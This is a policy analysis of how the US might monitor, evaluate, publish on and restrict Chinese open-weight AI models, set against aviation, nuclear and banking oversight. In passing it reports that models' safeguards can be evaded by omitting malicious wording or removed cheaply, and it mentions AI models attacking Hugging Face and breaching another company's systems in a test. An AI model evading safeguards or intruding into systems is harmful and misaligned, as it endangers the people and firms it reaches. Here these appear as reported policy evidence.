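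Incident reports would cover only cases where something went wrong. According to Yeni Şafak, the House committees did not establish that Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak at any of the three companies they studied, so an incident-reporting rule would not have shown how much those companies used the models. Victims also often can't tell which model an attacker used. In the South Korean bank case, researchers identified the model because the attacker was careless.

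The committees also want an independent board to investigate serious incidents. The Department of Homeland Security had a similar Cyber Safety Review Board until January 2025, when the new administration dismissed its members. That board could not subpoena companies, so a successor without that power would again depend on what companies chose to hand over.

### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials would address hidden ancestry most directly. It is modeled on software bills of materials, which list the outside code in a program so that users can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. If a hospital's chatbot came with a list that included GLM-5.2, the hospital would know to act on a warning about that model. The House committees also want standards for identifying where a model came from.

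The list is only as accurate as the information suppliers pass along. Suppose a company in Singapore fine-tunes Kimi, a software firm in Manila builds a chatbot on the result, and a reseller installs it in a hospital. If each passed on an accurate list 80 percent of the time, the hospital would get an accurate one only about half the time. An American law wouldn't bind any of them unless they sold to American customers. A Philippine rule for hospital suppliers would improve a monitor's count in Manila more than any American law could.

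Companies will probably object mainly because they want to keep secret which models they build on. Anysphere didn't say at first that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, and competitors would have learned this from a public list on the first day. A confidential list for customers and regulators would harm such a company less, but outside researchers couldn't use it. Whoever writes the standard must also decide whether developers have to list Kimi when they train a model on its answers. If they do, developers will have to investigate training data they may have collected from across the internet.

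### If Chinese developers stop publishing weights

In July 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese AI models, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). The commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and CNAS (2026) notes that the options went as far as barring public release. Days later, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", though he also warned about AI in the same speech.

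Draft rules that Beijing published on 16 October would require developers to get a license before exporting the weights of any model that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published the same month, describes the draft as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open-weight models. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3, and Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

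The draft may be less strict than it sounds. It exempts technology that is already public, and exports of open-source AI could get automatic licenses, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville says the key question is whether this means extra paperwork or real control. But he also lists technologies that developers couldn't export at all, including AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code. An ordinary chatbot might therefore get a license automatically, while a stronger successor to GLM-5.3 might have to stay in China. This resembles the tiered system that Cheung and Wang described in August.

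Chinese labs have commercial reasons to close their models too. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that some labs had begun to keep their newest weights private by April, and that ChinaTalk argued then that they couldn't go on training expensive models and giving them away. The new licenses that require large customers to sign separate agreements also suggest that labs are restricting access for commercial reasons.

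However, people have been predicting a crackdown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (August 2026) notes that "the open releases have kept coming". The Strategist forecasts a mix of open and closed models, which seems the safest prediction. The draft could even speed up releases in the short run. According to ChinaTalk, labs have a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

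If Chinese labs stopped releasing the weights of their strongest models, secret sources would become more important for judging what those models can do. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the ministry told Reuters the restrictions would not cover paid access through apps and online services. But with only an account, CAISI couldn't compare a closed model's weights with an older model's or remove its safeguards. If a lab offered a model only inside China, there might be no public evidence of what it can do.

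Usage records could also move out of American reach. Z.ai now sells access through Amazon's cloud service, and US authorities can subpoena Amazon. The Straits Times reports that under the draft, running a covered model overseas would count as an export, but a Chinese company could qualify for an automatic license if it ran the model on its own foreign servers. Z.ai would then have a reason to serve Malaysian customers from a Chinese-owned data center, whose logs US authorities couldn't demand.

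Beijing has started to collect data that an American monitor would want. Since 16 October, Chinese exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, stating the recipient, the user and the intended use. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing wants the data to decide what to license. The register could become the best record of which foreign companies receive advanced Chinese AI, but an American monitor could probably see it only if an intelligence agency stole a copy.

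However, adoption might become easier to measure. A bank that pays Alibaba every month has a contract and bills, so it can answer a survey more accurately than one whose engineers downloaded Qwen two years ago. The case for having an intelligence agency lead the monitoring would therefore grow stronger for capabilities but not for adoption.

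## Whether the monitor should also restrict, and whether it should publish

Indonesia's financial regulator might tell the U.S. government how many Indonesian banks run Qwen, but it would probably be less willing if the office asking could cut those banks off from American chips or name them in a public report. A monitor's powers therefore affect what it can find out. People disagree about whether the monitor should be able to restrict models and their users, and about how much it should publish.

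### Whether the monitor should have power to act

People who want one body to both watch and act cite past warnings that went unheeded. Huawei is one example, and the House Homeland Security Committee adds the Chinese drone maker DJI. Federal agencies, police departments and power companies were already using DJI's cheap drones when the government moved to restrict new foreign-made models in December 2025. If a monitor could only issue warnings, the same thing might happen with AI.

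They also argue that a regulator has to keep paying someone to collect facts, because it can't enforce a rule without them. In November 2026, BIS announced an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips remotely, according to Mint. To enforce it, BIS will have to find out who rents those chips. No official needed CAISI's download counts to make a decision, which may be why CAISI stopped including them in its reports after 2025. But an agency may stop collecting data for a rule once the rule ends. BIS no longer updates its dashboard of chip allocations under the abandoned 2025 rule.

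Opponents reply that companies and foreign governments share less with a body that can punish them. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* warned that compulsory disclosure could expose business secrets and that monitoring could be costly for smaller companies. Fear of a penalty would give companies another reason to withhold information. Airbnb and DoorDash gave the House committees detailed answers. The two chairmen then recommended banning Chinese models from federal contract work and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them, according to Yeni Şafak. The next company to receive such a letter may answer in less detail.

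Opponents also worry that an agency judged by its controls will see threats that justify them. This is plausible, but there is little evidence of it in AI so far. When the administration shelved BIS's rule on companies owned by listed firms, it was under pressure from Beijing to restrict less. An agency that enforces controls can therefore have reasons to play down a threat as well as to exaggerate it.

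### Crash investigators, nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the rules. In 1972 a DC-10 airliner lost a cargo door over Ontario but landed safely. The board recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor, but the FAA let the manufacturer handle the problem through voluntary notices. In 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board. This supports the view that others can ignore a monitor that lacks enforcement power.

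Congress separated accident investigation from transportation regulation. It made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent in 1975, and the law requires the Transportation Department to answer, within 90 days, each recommendation the board sends it. By the board's own count, recipients adopt about four in five of its recommendations.

The FAA learned that pilots withhold information from an agency that can suspend their licenses. In 1975 it set up a program for them to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. A year later it handed the program to NASA, which has no power over pilots and removes names from the reports. NASA has since received more than two million reports.

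A monitor of AI models could copy the confidential reports and the 90-day deadline. But the FAA can order every American airline to repair or ground an aircraft, and no agency could do the same for an open-weight model like GLM-5.3, because the machines that hold it aren't registered as planes are. Crash investigations also often take a year or more, longer than any current estimate of the capability lag.

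The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors don't punish anyone either. They report to a board of 35 countries, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. On 12 June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July. Israel must have planned the attack well before the vote, but Iran still treated the inspectors as part of the threat.

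Foreign partners will probably judge an AI monitor the same way, by what the whole US government does with the facts. The comparison with nuclear inspection fails because no treaty requires anyone to declare copies of Qwen, whereas countries have to declare their uranium and inspectors can check those declarations against what they find.

The Federal Reserve, by contrast, examines banks and can also fine them or order them to change their practices. Banks can't refuse its examiners, and the examiners' reports are normally confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from examiners, about three times the average for similar banks. The Fed's review concluded that supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not acted forcefully enough.

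A bank needs permission from American regulators to take deposits in the United States, but Moonshot can post model weights online without asking them. The comparison works better for American hosting sites and cloud companies, which a regulator could examine much as the Fed examines banks.

The FAA and the Fed both had the power to act and hesitated, so giving a monitor enforcement powers wouldn't guarantee that it would act. The pilots' reports are the best evidence for separating monitoring from enforcement, at least where the monitor depends on volunteers, as it would for most information about adoption abroad. Separation matters less for BIS's license records, which exporters have to supply anyway.

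### Publishing test results

*If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, by Colville, explains that Chinese labs must report serious security incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai has removed from its website a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and says that future findings will go through state databases. For a hospital in Manila, an American or British evaluation may be one of the few detailed accounts of GLM-5.3's dangers that don't come from its developer.

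Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Two July reports gave different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2, and outsiders could notice the change because both reports were public. A similar discrepancy in a classified assessment might go unnoticed for years. Analysts expected less public sharing if security agencies took more control of testing from CAISI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

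However, the same finding can help an attacker. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 showed defenders that they shouldn't rely on the model's safeguards, but it also showed criminals how to get around them by leaving malicious wording out of their requests. The report probably gave criminals little help, because anyone who downloaded the model could have discovered this in an afternoon. Publishing a working attack would be much more dangerous.

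A high score can also advertise a model to attackers. But when an attacker broke into South Korean banks soon after CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking, they relied mainly on a weaker DeepSeek model. This is only one case, but the attacker doesn't seem to have simply chosen the model with the best government score.

CNAS proposes a compromise. Alongside its public 72-hour assessments, Commerce would give the government any classified parts within 96 hours. The Energy Department's laboratories would test the most sensitive uses in secret, then write summaries that officials could declassify. A utility could then learn that a model was good at attacking control systems without the public learning how the testers had done it.

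Publication can also turn into promotion. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Hartford called CAISI's 2025 evaluation an exercise in "narrative control" and pointed out that it contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft. CAISI had instead tested how easily outsiders could hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models. But a reader who saw only Lutnick's claim that "American AI dominates" could reasonably wonder whether the evaluation was meant to inform buyers or to win customers.

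Findings can also mislead people who apply them to the wrong product. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a test by CTGT, a San Francisco AI company. A DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. When CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, the new model answered that there was evidence that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". A censorship score for a DeepSeek model might therefore be a poor guide to a product distilled from it. But Airbnb customizes Qwen's weights directly, which may preserve more of the original model's behavior.

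CNAS also wants Commerce to announce in advance which models it will test. If Commerce committed to publishing every result as well, it couldn't quietly drop an evaluation in which a Chinese model did well.

### Whether evaluations changed adoption

There seems to be no study of whether CAISI's evaluations changed anyone's choice of model, but overall usage figures don't suggest a large effect. Rogin and Frankel report that Chinese models' share of tokens on OpenRouter nearly tripled between January and August 2026, to close to 60 percent. CAISI had criticized DeepSeek and Moonshot models before that period and DeepSeek's V4 Pro midway through it. The Chinese share might have grown even faster without those reports.

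Some adoption figures can't show the effect of publication because they predate it. DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about 25 percent more than OpenAI's gpt-oss received in its first month, according to TechRepublic. CAISI included that number in its first evaluation. NIST's report on Kimi K2 Thinking likewise included the model's weak first-month downloads, so the report can't have caused them.

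Individual decisions don't show much effect either. Anysphere released Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5, three months after CAISI's mixed report on Kimi K2 Thinking. One of CAISI's criticisms was that the earlier model was heavily censored in Chinese, which would hardly matter to most people buying a coding tool. According to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, even a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

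The evaluations CAISI published through September covered models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, but not Qwen, the most downloaded family. So they gave Airbnb no direct reason to reconsider using Qwen.

Political pressure seems to have had more effect. When Cursor said it might phase out Chinese models, it cited geopolitical risk, not test results. After the committees' inquiry, Airbnb told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". Neither statement shows that a company has stopped using a Chinese model.

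Adoption may also be the wrong measure of success. Uren reports that DoorDash treats its models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and accepts only secure file formats. A company that took such precautions after reading an evaluation would be safer even if it kept using the model, but download counts would not change.

Evaluations may not change many minds in Washington. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that tests over the past year have consistently ranked Chinese models behind American ones, yet people still describe China as catching up or winning. Qian thinks the cause is more psychological than technical. An agency that published careful results every month could still face demands for restrictions that its results didn't support.

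### The case for reviewing and banning open-weight models

The Trump administration's voluntary review of advanced models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, considers this a mistake. His example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got into another company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from the testing 1.1 needed.

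A stronger reason for early review is that nobody can recall the weights after release. Two years earlier, Withers's *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) also challenged the comparison with open-source software. When more people can read ordinary code, they can find and fix more of its flaws. But the danger of a powerful model also comes from what its users choose to do with it, and letting more people inspect the model won't prevent that.

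MacCarthy wants Congress to make reviews mandatory and ban models that fail. The usual objection is that people will already have copies, but he argues that users would still need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company such as Amazon to run them, and that US law can reach both. He thinks a ban would push the model underground, and ordinary companies wouldn't want to use it.

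This argument is fairly persuasive for a model as large as Kimi K3, which few organizations can run on their own machines. It is weaker for small models and models shared over BitTorrent, and weakest for users abroad, since a company in Jakarta could rent servers from Alibaba. MacCarthy accepts that foreign facilities are the real enforcement problem. He proposes cooperating with China on narrow dangers that worry both governments, and thinks the United States would have more leverage if every model had to pass a U.S. review before being sold in the country.

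He also argues that safeguards are worth requiring even if people can remove them. The House chairmen estimate that removing them from GLM-5.3 takes a few thousand dollars of computing power. That cost might deter a teenager, but it would be trivial for a criminal gang.

A ban would also make the monitor's job harder. If Hugging Face removed a model, the model's download count would stop being useful, and Americans who kept running it would have a reason to hide that they were. Officials would need good figures from before the ban to judge whether it had worked.

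### Why open-model advocates distrust monitoring

Open-model advocates think restrictions would mainly hurt legitimate users. In a July 2026 letter, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies warned that a ban would raise American start-ups' costs while foreign competitors kept their access. They cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products.

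The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* argues that the law should target harmful conduct, whatever software someone uses. Its best example is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Hosted models blocked the company's attempts to analyze the attack, so it used a Chinese open-weight model, which a broad ban might have made unavailable.

Monitoring alone wouldn't take these models away, but advocates have reasons to think it could lead to restrictions that would. NTIA's plan included restrictions among the possible responses once a risk crossed a threshold. MacCarthy, who supports reviews, says they need bans "to have any teeth". He also calls the present review "voluntary in name only", because companies know the government could respond to a refusal with export controls. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes a description of the American system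 as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime for frontier models". A start-up might reasonably see a monitor's questionnaire as the first step toward a license requirement.

So far, the government has done less than advocates feared. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. It describes a mix of procurement bans, technical defenses and support for American competitors. The Atlantic Council notes that earlier alarms about encryption and Bitcoin didn't end in outright bans either. But in July The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that the White House favored banning specific models (*US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*). Officials would need some kind of monitoring to choose which models to ban.

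Both sides include companies with money at stake. Most of the large companies that signed another July letter, which opposed regulating open-weight models, have business interests in such models. OpenAI signed too, but the Times reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which compete with their own on price.

A monitor's findings could also support alternatives to restrictions. The House chairmen want a national program to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and government customers. A monitor could help by finding out which tasks companies give to Chinese models and why American ones don't suit them. Companies would have less reason to hide their use of Qwen from an office trying to offer them a better model.

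### What evidence could change minds

An experiment could test whether companies withhold information from an agency that can punish them. BIS and CAISI could each send the same confidential, voluntary questions about AI models to 200 randomly chosen companies. If 60 percent answered CAISI and only 35 percent answered BIS, supporters of a combined agency would have to accept that enforcement powers reduce what the monitor learns. If response rates were similar and spot checks showed the answers were equally accurate, the case for separation would be much weaker.

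Supporters of separation should also reconsider their position if other agencies ignored the monitor's warnings. The monitor could record each serious warning and whether the responsible department answered within 90 days, or sooner for an urgent threat. If most of the first dozen got no answer, Congress would have good reason to let the monitor impose restrictions itself, or at least to penalize departments that didn't reply.

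OpenRouter's weekly data could help settle the argument about publication. Suppose use of a model fell by 15 percent in the month after a critical report, while use of similar models that CAISI hadn't tested rose by 5 percent. The 20-point difference would be a rough estimate of the report's effect, though it would take many such reports to rule out chance. Security companies could make the same comparison for models used in attacks. If criminals repeatedly switched to models soon after official reports rated their hacking ability highly, supporters of publication would have to accept longer delays or less detail.

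Supporters of bans should change their minds if removing a model from American hosting sites and clouds barely reduced its use in attacks. Open-model advocates would have to moderate their position if investigators found a serious attack that depended on an open-weight model and that the attacker couldn't have carried out with a closed model or older tools. The South Korean breaches don't meet that standard, because the banks' own weak security made them easier to attack. A proven backdoor in a popular Chinese model would probably change more minds than either finding. Officials have long worried about one, but according to Semafor nobody has produced solid evidence that one exists.
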